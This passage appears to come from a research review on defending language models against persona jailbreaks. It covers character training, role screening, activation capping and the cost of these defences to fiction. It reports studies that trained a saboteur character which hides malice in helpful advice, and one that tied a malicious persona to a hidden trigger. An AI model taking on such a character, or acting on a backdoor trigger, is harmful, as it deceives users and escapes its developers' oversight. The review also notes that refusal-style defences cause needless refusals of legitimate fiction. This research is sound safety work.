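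In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing character training as a defence. They invented a kind, honest and upright person and trained models on that person's answers to hundreds of questions from personality and values surveys. They chose these questions because different characters answer them differently, so each answer reveals a lot about the speaker. They then expanded the answers into varied scenarios and added a small number of refusals of jailbreak prompts.

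Compared with ordinary refusal training, the method generally made models more robust to unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak and to attacks that supply the beginning of the answer, and it caused fewer needless refusals. This fits the norm-salience view, because most of the training concerned what the character values. But the gains were mainly in base models. The method helped only some post-trained models, which matter more because they are the ones developers release as chat models.

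### Good roles and bad roles

One objection to these defences is that a model that readily adopts good roles may adopt bad ones just as readily. Maiya and colleagues trained 11 characters, and used the same method to produce a loving one and a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, models that had learnt a malicious character were far more likely to give harmful answers to matching persona attacks than the original models, which almost never did. The researchers also tied the malicious character to a trigger, and the model mostly kept refusing until the trigger appeared.

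These results are a warning about who trains a model, and are less informative about users, who can only write prompts. The risk from users depends on whether training a model to respond to a good role in a prompt also makes it respond to a bad one, which nobody seems to have tested directly. In MD-Trace, DeepSeek-v3.2 became much safer as a paragon and much more dangerous as a villain, as the objection predicts. But Llama-3.1-70B became safer as both, so a model can become safer in a good role without becoming more dangerous in a bad one.

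Ziheng and colleagues answer the objection by proposing to screen roles before the model adopts them. They asked four models to classify 50 malicious role descriptions, half of them subtle, and the models got 98% to 100% right. But every description was malicious, so a model that called every role malicious would have scored 100%. The test doesn't measure how often a screen would wrongly reject an innocent role or a gangster in a crime novel.

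Capping avoids the problem by resisting all roles distant from the assistant, but it therefore pulls back the angel role as well as the demon role.

### The cost to fiction

Anchoring is most likely to damage fiction, because writing fiction moves a model away from the default persona. Lu and colleagues found that asking a model to write in a particular author's voice caused this drift. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that steering with internal features that separate the assistant from a story also moves a model between the assistant and role-play. These features included some that were barely active when the model spoke as the assistant. If models use partly the same mechanisms for both distinctions, a defence that suppresses role-play may suppress storytelling too.

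None of the four tests Lu and colleagues used to check for lost abilities involved fiction, and it is also hard to tell how often capping would interfere with it. They set the minimum score at the 25th percentile of the answers in their role data, which they say is about the default persona's average. Capping would alter nearly every character if the minimum is the default persona's average, since nearly all score lower, but it would leave most characters unaffected if only a quarter of the answers fall below the minimum.

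MD-Shield is more promising for fiction because it is designed to let purely fictional harm through, and it kept role fidelity high. But the main results cover only harmful requests. Qin and colleagues measured whether a villain refuses to help with real crimes, but not whether it still plots freely within the story, which a novelist would also want.
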